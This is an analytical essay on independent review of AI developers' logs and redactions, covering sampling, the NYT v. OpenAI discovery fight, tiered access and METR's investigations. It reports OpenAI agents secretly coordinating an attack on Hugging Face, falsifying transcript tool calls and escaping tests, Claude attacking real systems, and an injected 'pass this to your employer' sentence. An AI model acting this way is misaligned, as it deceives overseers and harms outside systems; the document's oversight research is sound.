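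If the reader finds one wrongful withholding, the upper limit rises to about 4.7%, or 21 records. The developer should then find out what caused the mistake and check whether it affected the other sessions, because a software rule that mislabelled one session has probably mislabelled others.

The developer must finalize the list before the reviewer chooses the sample. Otherwise, the developer could quietly correct or remove doubtful entries. The developer could first give the reviewer a cryptographic hash of the whole list, which would reveal any later change, and the reviewer would then draw random numbers to select the sample.

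The reviewer may be unable to open some of the chosen sessions. Customer contracts forbid disclosure of 150 of the 450 sessions, so a random sample of 100 would include about 33 of these. If the customers refuse permission, the reviewer should report those sessions as unchecked, not count them as correct or replace them with ones that are easier to open. If the reviewer drew all 100 from the 300 sessions with sensitive personal data and found no mistakes, up to nine of the 300 could still be wrong, and the result would not apply to the contract sessions.

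### Sampling the unflagged sessions

The developer's scan did not flag the clinic session, so no list of flagged sessions would have included it. To estimate how many others the scan missed, a reader can check a random sample of the 194,000 unflagged sessions. If a sample of 1,500 contains no missed cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.2%, or about 390 sessions.

In the same example, the reviewer found 54 sessions in which the agent had ignored a user's instruction. The scan could have missed seven times as many without any appearing in the sample. To lower the limit to 54, someone would have to read about 10,800 sessions and find no missed cases. At the 50 documents an hour that some legal reviewers manage, this would take 216 hours, compared with 30 for the original sample. Long agent transcripts would take much longer.

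Reading the sample also intrudes on people whose sessions gave no sign of a problem. To limit this, the developer could mask the text first and let only a few approved people read it, on its premises. Its own staff could read all 1,500, and an outsider could reread 150 to see whether the two readings agree. The GDPR's restrictions on health data would still apply.

A narrower sample can give a more useful answer. Suppose agents forwarded mail in 10,000 of the unflagged sessions. If the reader checked 1,500 of those and found no improper disclosure, the upper limit on sessions with an improper disclosure would be 20 of the 10,000. The result would not cover disclosures made by other means, such as a browser.

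These figures assume that readers recognise every fault. If they notice only half, the limit for the 194,000 sessions doubles to about 780. The developer can measure the share of faults that readers notice by including some cases with known faults in the sample without telling them.

Sampling is little help in finding very rare events. In Anthropic's wider search, the first stage passed over about 472 million transcripts. If staff had read 1,500 of these at random and found nothing, up to 944,000 could still have contained an incident. To find such events, a developer has to search every record and rely on outside evidence, such as a victim's report.

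### Records that were false when written

None of these checks can correct a record that was false from the start. A fingerprint would preserve the office agent's misleading reply as written. An agent could also write a false account of its actions before the system calculates a fingerprint, as OpenAI's agents could have done when they falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident. A match would then prove only that nobody had changed the false account since the fingerprint was calculated.

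A record can also mislead without anyone intending it. In Anthropic's four incidents, the transcripts accurately preserved prompts wrongly stating that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic also reported in July that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based solely on the model's written reasoning.

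A developer can reduce the risk by having a separate system record each tool call and its result in storage that the agent cannot change. Investigators can then compare the agent's account with evidence from elsewhere. The Philadelphia police did this after Anthropic contacted them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in their website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

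## Challenging a withholding and opening protected content

A reviewer may confirm that the developer's counts add up and its fingerprints match, but still think the developer was wrong to withhold a session. Someone then has to decide whether the reviewer may read the text, in what form and where. The best-documented dispute of this kind arose in a copyright case, when the New York Times and other publishers asked to read ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected on its users' behalf, and two federal judges ruled for the publishers on that request.

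### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers asked OpenAI for chat logs related to their articles. In its first objection to the order that followed, OpenAI (2025) explained that it could not just search for them, because it compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where only a few details such as the date remain searchable. To find every chat that mentioned the Times, it would have had to decompress billions of others.

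OpenAI and the publishers agreed to use a sample, then argued about its size. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a method that called for more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's figure, and in August they picked the conversations from a list of metadata. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the sample was random and covered consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded business accounts, education accounts and API users.

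OpenAI spent the autumn unpacking the sample and removing identifying details. On October 14 the publishers asked it to commit to handing over all 20 million conversations. OpenAI replied that it would hand over only the relevant ones. The publishers accused it of breaking an agreement, which OpenAI denied making, and went to court the next day.

OpenAI proposed its alternative on October 30. It would find chats connected to the publishers' work using search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article. For the other chats, it would supply only labels from automated classifiers, showing what people had used ChatGPT for. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were related to their work, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

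### Privacy and relevance

OpenAI's main privacy argument was that a conversation can be private even if nobody can tell who wrote it. In its second objection, OpenAI (2025) told the court that its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not meant to remove medical details, source code or trading strategies. OpenAI also doubted that the users would stay anonymous. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 people without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

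The users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. OpenAI added that the court had treated the Times more gently than it had treated the users. The Times had resisted handing over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models, citing reporters' privilege, and magistrate judge Ona Wang had refused to order their disclosure.

The publishers based their case for the whole sample largely on OpenAI's defence. OpenAI says training on their articles was fair use, a US copyright exception that depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original. As National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains, chats that copy nothing from the Times could still show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for the newspaper. OpenAI accepted that such chats had some general relevance, but thought classifier labels would be enough to study them.

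### Why the judges ordered the whole sample

Wang sided with the publishers in *Order*, a two-page ruling of November 7, 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why its "exhaustive de-identification" and the existing protective order were inadequate. A protective order limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. Wang also pointed to a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to produce a full sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the judge there had never had to weigh the users' privacy.

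On December 3 Wang refused to reconsider. This time she addressed relevance directly, finding that chats reproducing articles were relevant to the publishers' claims and that the other chats were relevant to OpenAI's defence. The next day she ordered OpenAI to give the same sample to the authors who were also suing it.

District judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026, relying on three safeguards that Wang had identified. OpenAI held tens of billions of logs, so disclosing only a sample limited how many people it affected. De-identification made it harder for readers to learn whose chats they were reading. The protective order bound those readers, who were the publishers' outside lawyers and consultants, not their newsrooms.

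OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls because a judge had not limited it to relevant ones. Stein thought covert recordings of doubtful legality raised much stronger privacy interests, whereas ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. He also found no authority that required Wang to choose the least burdensome method or explain why she had rejected OpenAI's, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog. He could overturn her orders only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, and he concluded that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in ABA Journal.

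This reasoning is weakest on voluntary submission. Someone who types a medical history into ChatGPT has not chosen to show it to a newspaper's lawyers, and a relative mentioned in the chat has not chosen to share anything. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* describes a chat, found by Washington Post reporters, in which someone asked for help with a complaint to the police. The details would probably have identified the family even without the account name. OpenAI's software would have removed names too, but it would have left the rest of the story. However, OpenAI had chosen to keep the logs. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, said that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

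### What happened next

OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says it gave access under controls intended to stop the publishers from copying or printing material that was not directly relevant. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that on January 15 Wang told the company it had redacted the conversations to a "frankly mindboggling" extent and must quickly redo the work with a lighter touch. A month earlier, OpenAI had warned that its process would leave private details in the text. The redactions could have been both excessive and incomplete, because software that masks too many harmless words can still miss private details such as a diagnosis.

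In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text.

On July 9 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegation that the company deleted conversations and hid for two years that it had tools to search for their content. They also allege that it made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", quoted in World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. If the publishers are right, OpenAI's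 first explanation for not searching the logs, which led both sides to use sampling, was misleading.

In October OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, about one in 830,000, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026). N-gram matching would probably have found those 24 without anyone reading the rest, but it would have been much worse at finding close paraphrases and could not have shown how often people used ChatGPT in place of a newspaper. As of early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

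### How far the case applies to safety review

The case shows that a court can order a developer to open a very large number of private chats, and that the other side may not accept a promise to search them and report back. It also suggests that a developer's own claims can widen what a reviewer needs to see. If a developer says its office agent almost never ignores instructions, a reviewer must look at ordinary sessions as well as flagged ones to test that claim.

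But the publishers had a lawsuit and a judge, and most safety reviewers have neither. A random sample suited the publishers because they wanted to measure how people use ChatGPT in general, but an investigator of the clinic incident wants one particular session. The publishers' sample would have excluded that session because it came from an employer's account. The judges also applied US discovery rules, so their orders do not settle what a developer may share voluntarily under the GDPR. Their rulings concerned consumer chats, whereas the log of an agent that reads a mailbox contains messages from people who never used the AI system. The argument that people submitted their messages voluntarily would be weaker still for them.

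### Five levels of access

A developer and a reviewer can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing in advance on several levels of access, starting with the least intrusive. No law or standard sets out the levels below. They draw on the OpenAI orders, on Illinois's rule that auditors may have to read unredacted documents on the developer's premises, and on the proposal by Charnock and colleagues that a developer should give evaluators what they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse.

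| Level | When a reviewer can use it | Who decides | What it could add in the clinic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate answers | For any approved safety question | Privacy staff, under rules set in advance | How often the agent forwards files against instructions |
| Masked text | When the question concerns particular sessions | Privacy staff, by a deadline | The worker's instruction, the tool calls, and the fact that a medical letter went to 14 people |
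| Full text on the developer's premises | When masking hides a fact that matters, or to check a sample of the masking | A senior manager outside the product team | Whether something in the letter prompted the agent to forward it |
| Full text before a neutral person | When the developer refuses, or the reviewer disputes its reason | The neutral person | Whether the letter justifies the developer's claim |
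| A copy | When the reviewer has to run independent tests, or the original may disappear | A court, a regulator with the power, or the developer with any consent it needs | A chance to rerun the incident |

The third level matters because masked text can contain the cause of an error. Suppose the clinic letter contained the sentence "Please pass this to your employer." The agent might have followed that sentence as an instruction instead of following the worker's request. If the developer had masked the body of the letter as medical text, the reviewer would have missed the probable cause and might have blamed the model's judgement in general. One supervised reading would reveal the sentence, and the reviewer could describe it in the report without disclosing the medical treatment.

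The fourth level gives the reviewer less than the third, because only the neutral person reads the text. It comes later because it costs more and exposes the worker's letter to another stranger. Reviewers should usually have to explain why their current level is not enough before moving to the next, but an emergency justifies skipping levels. For example, if agents may still be forwarding medical letters, a reviewer should not spend a week waiting for aggregate figures.

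### Who pays for delay

A developer that delays usually keeps its secrets for longer and loses little by it, while the reviewer runs out of time. The publishers first asked for logs in May 2024 and won their final ruling on the 20 million logs in January 2026, 20 months later. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, and that the publishers want OpenAI to pay their legal fees for getting evidence they say it improperly withheld.

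Few safety reviewers would have time for a dispute like that. In the invented entry for the clinic session, the head of privacy promises to answer requests within ten working days. The three investigators who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident were there for six days, so an answer that took the full ten working days would have reached them after they left.

Three rules would shift some of the burden from the reviewer to the developer. A request should immediately suspend deletion of the session. If the developer misses the deadline, the request should go to the neutral person automatically, at the developer's expense. The reviewer should also be allowed to publish the dates of each request and reply. Developers need protection too, because a reviewer could ask for thousands of sessions without a good reason. The neutral person could make that reviewer pay for the wasted work,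 but a small research group might then be afraid to ask for anything. It might be better to allow each reviewer a fixed number of free requests and require a short written reason for any beyond that.

### Choosing a neutral reader

A judge who reads disputed documents in private has the power to demand them and no stake in the result. Outside court, a developer and a reviewer have to use a contract to give a neutral person the same power. They should choose that person before any dispute arises, because afterwards each side will prefer someone likely to agree with it. The person should not depend on the developer for other work, and needs to understand agent transcripts well enough to see that a search term or a line of reasoning text can reveal a diagnosis.

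Deciding who pays is awkward because developers have most of the money. US courts offer a useful model in how they divide the fee of a special master, an outsider whom a judge appoints to handle part of a case. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the court to consider the parties' means and which party is more responsible for the need for a master. Under a similar rule for AI logs, the developer would pay most of the fee in an ordinary dispute and all of it if it had withheld sessions carelessly.

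The neutral person should answer narrow questions, such as whether the stated reason for withholding is valid and whether the developer could release a masked version. The answer might read: "The letter contains health data. Entries 3 and 6 do not, and the developer should disclose them." The neutral person should also compare the transcript's fingerprint with the one deposited when the session ended, to check that the developer supplied the original.

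Masking needs the same kind of check. Judge Wang could tell OpenAI to redo its redactions because the publishers could complain to her. Where there is no judge, the neutral person could compare 100 masked sessions with their originals and count the private details the software missed and the harmless words it removed.

### Running the reviewer's questions on the developer's side

Software can answer some questions without showing anyone the text. In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer sends a query, the developer runs it on the full logs, and the reviewer gets back a count or a few masked extracts. OpenAI offered the publishers an arrangement like this. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that the party controlling the search tool also controls what it finds, and that the other party can't check whether the results are complete or try a different idea.

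Searches miss relevant sessions largely because people word things differently. A search for "don't say why" would miss the office worker who asked the agent to tell the team "without giving the reason". The reviewer can measure such gaps by adding invented sessions to the logs. Suppose the reviewer adds 50 in which an agent ignores an instruction, each worded differently, and the search finds 40, or 80%. If it also finds 60 real sessions, the true number is probably around 75. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the invented sessions match real ones, because real users may phrase things in ways the reviewer did not think of.

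A secure enclave, which uses the protected hardware of confidential computing, can reduce the need for trust on both sides. A review might go as follows:

1. The developer and the reviewer agree on a program and on what it may release, such as counts and masked extracts.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it, which both sides compare with the version they agreed on.
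3. The developer sends the logs and the reviewer sends the questions, both encrypted with keys that only the enclave can use.
4. The program releases the permitted results and erases the rest.

The enclave keeps the users' text from the reviewer and the reviewer's questions from the developer. But it can't detect whether the developer left out 3,000 sessions before sending the logs, so the reviewer still has to compare counts. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from protected hardware. And the agreed results can expose someone, especially if the reviewer can ask unlimited questions.

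### Keeping the reviewer's questions private

Reviewers may also have confidential information to protect, though discussions of log access mostly concern what the logs contain. The publishers refused to negotiate search terms partly because they feared the terms would reveal their work product, meaning their lawyers' thinking about the case. OpenAI called this fear unsubstantiated because both sides had already exchanged search terms for other evidence.

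In a safety review the concern is easier to justify. If a developer learns which phrases a reviewer treats as signs that agents are working together, it can train its next model until the phrases disappear, perhaps without changing the behaviour. It might do this in good faith, treating the reviewer's list as faults to fix. A reviewer's question can also expose a source. If an employee privately tells a reviewer about the clinic session, and the reviewer then asks for the session of March 10 at 9:40, the developer can guess that one of the few people who had read it talked.

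The reviewer could hide the important question among many others. Asking for every session in which an agent forwarded mail that week would protect the employee, but it would expose many more users' messages or require much more masking. One advantage of handing over a whole sample, as Wang ordered, is that the publishers' experts could test their ideas without telling OpenAI what they were looking for. By contrast, when the outside groups in Anthropic's pilot studied conversations in aggregate, Anthropic's staff reviewed every question first.

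With complete secrecy, nobody could stop a reviewer from using the system to look up a particular person. An enclave could refuse any question that matches fewer than 50 sessions, but it would then also refuse the question about the clinic letter. The best solution for such cases is probably a neutral person who could read the question, confirm that it has a proper safety purpose, and fetch the session without telling the developer who asked or why. The reviewer could also deposit a fingerprint of the questions before seeing any logs, and later use it to prove that they had not gone looking for something else.

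### Recording every opening

Anyone who opens a user's conversation, at any level, should leave a record. For the clinic session, the record might read: "March 13, 2026, 2:05 pm. Safety analyst 12 opened W-0417, entries 1 to 8, to investigate a misdirected email. Approved by the head of privacy. Nothing copied." The system should write this record automatically, because people who browse private conversations out of curiosity will not report themselves. It should also record exports and searches that display text, since someone can read parts of 200 conversations in search results without opening any of them.

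Such a record serves the user, who under EU law can usually learn when and why staff looked at their data. It also helps trace leaks and lets an auditor compare the reasons staff gave with what they opened. An analyst who cites a misdirected email and then reads the same person's chats for the past year would need to explain why the chats were relevant.

An access log can reveal what a reviewer is investigating, because it lists the sessions they opened. The neutral person could keep the part of the log that covers outside reviewers and release it to the developer when the report comes out. Users who ask about their own data might also have to wait, if the law allows it.

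### When a developer says that nobody looked

Access logs matter most when a developer has to show that something did not happen. Suppose a university team discusses its unpublished research with a developer's chatbot, and the developer later announces that its AI agents have made a very similar discovery. The team suspects that the developer's scientists read the team's chats or steered the agents towards the result.

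The developer replies that it did not train the model on users' conversations and that its scientists could not open them. Outsiders have to take the developer's word on both points unless someone independent can examine its records.

An auditor could test the claim about access with fairly little effort and without reading the team's chats. The university team could name the accounts it used, and the auditor could search the access log for anyone who opened those conversations before the announcement. The auditor would also need a list of what the developer's scientists had permission to open in the same months, in case someone had a route to the data that the log did not cover.

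The auditor could not settle the rest from the log. The auditor would need records of the training data to check the claim about training, and the agents' transcripts and staff instructions to find out whether people steered the agents. The developer wrote those instructions and ran those agents, so user privacy would be a poor reason to withhold the transcripts or the instructions.

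## What outside investigators tell the public about redactions

An outside investigator who reads protected records can rarely publish everything in them, so readers depend on the investigator to say whether the missing material matters. Since 2025, METR has tried several ways of doing this in its reports on AI developers. These methods are the closest thing so far to published withholding notices for AI safety evidence.

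### Judging a developer's redactions

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on "sabotage risk" from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe. The team could compare the full text with the version Anthropic planned to publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the argument and the redactions because Anthropic had asked for public comment on both.

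METR considered how much and what kind of text Anthropic had removed, whether Anthropic's published reasons were sound, and whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's interest in transparency. METR also considered materiality, meaning whether any missing passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. A judge ruling on a privilege claim mostly tests the reason for withholding, but materiality is closer to what an ordinary reader wants to know, which is whether the missing text would change the conclusion.

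Anthropic had removed technical details about its training data, training methods, internal research, and the differences between its models. It said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR accepted both reasons. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Readers could not have checked this themselves because they cannot see an unmarked deletion.

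One redaction hid the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a dramatic difference in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. METR considered this evidence especially important and recommended a public summary. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms, but it did not publish the estimate. Readers learned what kind of evidence existed and who had seen it, as they would from a good privilege-log entry. METR acknowledged that it could not directly verify the estimate.

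The review also exposed a problem that a reviewer who checked only the redacted passages would have missed. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave its motives out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

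### Wrong labels and private evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, assesses five redactions and questions two of their labels. Anthropic labeled four of them "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added "operational security". METR thought Anthropic had good reason for all five redactions but could have published part of one passage with little downside. The labels matter because readers may more readily accept a redaction that protects the public than one that protects the company.

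METR also marked the criticisms it had dropped because of private information. For example, it had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused fewer AI safety research tasks than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the criticism under the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence". The label shows readers where METR's judgement rests on evidence they cannot see, without revealing the explanation.

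Anthropic revised its report after reading the review, so METR published one review of the February 11 version and another of the March 3 version. METR (2026) recommends the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it and lets readers see what Anthropic had to fix. An appendix lists the two significant and six minor criticisms that METR removed after the revision.

A confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to redact METR's review or veto its publication. METR disclosed that it had reworded one minor criticism because the original revealed too much about changes in the model's training. A veto would have been harder for readers to detect than a redaction, which leaves a visible gap in a published document. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never came out. METR wants future agreements to allow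 redactions but not a general veto.

Some of the most useful corrections concerned material that Anthropic had not redacted. To show that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities, Anthropic cited a survey in which none of 16 staff believed that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first given positive answers and changed them after follow-up questions. Anthropic had disclosed this in another document but left it out of the risk report. METR (2026) found that, in a different report, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with that report's conclusion but thought the published evidence did not adequately support it.

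### The Frontier Risk Report and "qualified" statements

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

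The companies had no right to approve that report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

According to the redaction summary statement at the top, no company removed anything important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. This wording allows three outcomes for a redaction.

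| Redaction | What readers see |
|---|---|
| Important, and METR can describe it | A note in the text |
| Important, but METR and the company can't agree on a description | A "qualified" summary statement |
| Not important to METR's conclusions | Nothing |

A qualified statement is therefore a warning that the text leaves out something important without explaining the omission. Financial auditors also use the word "qualified" when they can approve a company's accounts only with a stated exception. An unqualified statement is somewhat reassuring, but the companies may still have removed material.

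METR disclosed that it noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a "subjective judgment call". The companies removed several "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and METR neither noted these deletions nor qualified its statement. That is reasonable for readers who care only about METR's conclusion. But if a company removed an anecdote about staff ignoring a monitoring alert, a regulator might open an inquiry because of it, even if METR didn't need it to judge the overall risk. A count of unmarked deletions for each company would have helped such readers without revealing much.

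Companies could also leave the pilot at any point before approving the release of their information, and METR would not announce their withdrawal. A reader who sees four names can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. This could bias the whole report, because a company with alarming results has the most reason to leave. Naming the participants at the start would remove the problem, but fewer companies might then agree to take part.

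An evaluator's own confidentiality rules can make withholding notices harder to write. METR warns its staff that confirming they lack access to something can reveal information by exclusion. Agencies use similar reasoning when they refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. The rule makes sense in casual conversation about an unreleased model, but readers of a safety report need to know what the evaluator could not see. Before the work begins, the evaluator should get permission to disclose those limits.

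### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR's fullest notice so far accompanies the August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to work alone on a hacking test called ExploitGym, had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On July 29 METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigators:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
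2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. It also agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. When it redacted something, the two sides looked for wording they could both accept. As in May, if they could not agree on how to describe an important redaction, a summary statement at the top would warn readers about it. Wijk and colleagues gave an unqualified statement.

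Some of the resulting notices are clear. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others and put every paraphrase in curly brackets, so readers can tell it from the agents' own words. They used angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant.

Other notices require more trust from readers. Wijk and colleagues calculated that, because of system resets, the transcripts were missing 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the message board. They judged this figure too high and put the loss at 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. The lower figure is consistent with a separate test that traced messages to the agents that wrote them, but readers can't check the correction itself, even though it concerns how complete the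 evidence is.

The redaction statement also does not cover every change that OpenAI influenced. Wijk and colleagues write that they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. These edits may have made the report fairer and easier to read. But an investigator could move an embarrassing finding from the summary to an appendix without removing a word of it, and readers would not learn of the move from a redaction notice. Publishing the company's comments, or the draft it commented on, would let readers judge the edits.

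### Testing the transcripts against the messages

The investigators had planned a single visit of two days. They made three visits because they kept finding that the transcripts were incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts supplied by then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Too many doubts about completeness to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5 and 6 | About 285 | A test showed that most of the relevant activity was missing |
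| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 | A nearly complete set, with evidence of falsified records |

For the test, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from a separate copy of the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. On the second visit, 15 of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

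OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search, like Anthropic's first search of its own evaluation records, depended on knowing in advance what the relevant runs would look like. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that selected any ExploitGym transcript mentioning the main message board.

The investigators then drew another 100 messages. An AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of them and attributed six more to agents in the set, leaving one unexplained. The report's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it may count one message twice. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. With one unexplained message in a random sample of 100, up to 4.7% of messages could still have come from agents outside the set, so the sample alone supports "over 95%" but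 not much more. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of the activity, because many had gaps or ended early.

This was a strong check because it compared two records that agents had created in different ways, and it had already exposed one inadequate set of transcripts. But the check could not reveal agents that never used the main board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and some agents involved in the incident also shared files elsewhere. OpenAI supplied both records, so the investigators depended on it for an accurate copy of the board.

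OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that it had removed anything. But the agents themselves had altered some records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or result did not match what had happened. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, though they could not rule out subtler ones.

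A statement that nobody at the company has redacted a transcript therefore does not guarantee that the transcript is true. The investigators discovered the successful falsifications only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If they had published after the first visit, even with an honest redaction statement, readers would not have learned that agents had corrupted part of the evidence.

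### What the terms left out

The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, dates that OpenAI chose. This scope excluded two things the company had disclosed, which were that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May onwards and that they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. In a proposal the month before, METR had recommended that such investigations examine all three questions.

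METR had also asked for much broader access. According to The Decoder, it wanted outside experts to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and it had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. In the Hugging Face case, an internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated the model and said even its own researchers could not use it, so nobody outside the company could test how it behaved under different instructions.

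US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September to ask why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests. Citing the New York Times, he complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. The agreed period was 18 days, but almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, so "a single week" describes the transcripts more accurately than the agreed period. He also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

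Blumenthal was promoting his own bill to require independent audits. The investigators' account does not support every suggestion in his letter, since it shows that OpenAI supplied much more data than it had at first. But he was right that the terms mattered. The redactions mostly removed technical details from answers that readers could still follow, whereas the limits on dates and topics prevented the investigators from answering some of the most important questions.

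The report by Wijk and colleagues came out two weeks before the letter, so it does not respond to it, but it does explain the date limits. OpenAI told the investigators that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to its software package system on that day, and July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face also gave July 13 as the date access was cut off, which matched the transcripts. The investigators praised OpenAI for answering questions and inviting them back twice, and they considered the exercise a strong precedent.

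Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged a conflict. They were concerned that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and wrote that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, added in Planned Obsolescence that the work began a week before OpenAI gave a public talk revealing more about the incident. The investigators may therefore have agreed to the dates without knowing everything that had happened outside them.

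Their explanation is convincing for a study of only the attack on Hugging Face. The narrow scope also helped them publish within a month, while the events could still influence decisions. The explanation is less convincing if the study is meant to show what OpenAI's agents had been doing, because the company chose the period using information that the investigators could not check. The investigators had little power to insist on more. Two experts quoted in Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

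### Treating scope as a form of withholding

A developer that doesn't want outsiders to see a record can redact it or agree to an investigation whose scope excludes it. A conventional redaction notice covers only redactions. The table applies this distinction to the Hugging Face report.

| What readers did not get | Why | Covered by the redaction statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model | OpenAI redacted them | Yes |
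| An independent account of the earlier message boards and later break-ins | OpenAI's choice of dates | No |
| An explanation of how training led to the behaviour | The agreed list of questions | No |
| Experiments on the main model | OpenAI had deactivated it | No |
| The effect of OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone | The investigators did not list those edits | No |

The investigators disclosed each of these limits somewhere in the report. But a reader who looked only at the top of the PDF would see the reassuring redaction statement and nothing about scope. The web version by Wijk and colleagues is better because it lists the dates covered directly above that statement.

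US courts already treat scope in a similar way. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party that objects to a request for documents to state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. The committee's note to the rule lets the party do this by stating the limits of its search, such as a range of dates. The party does not have to list every document outside those limits, which would often be impossible. The other side still knows where the search stopped and can dispute the limit.

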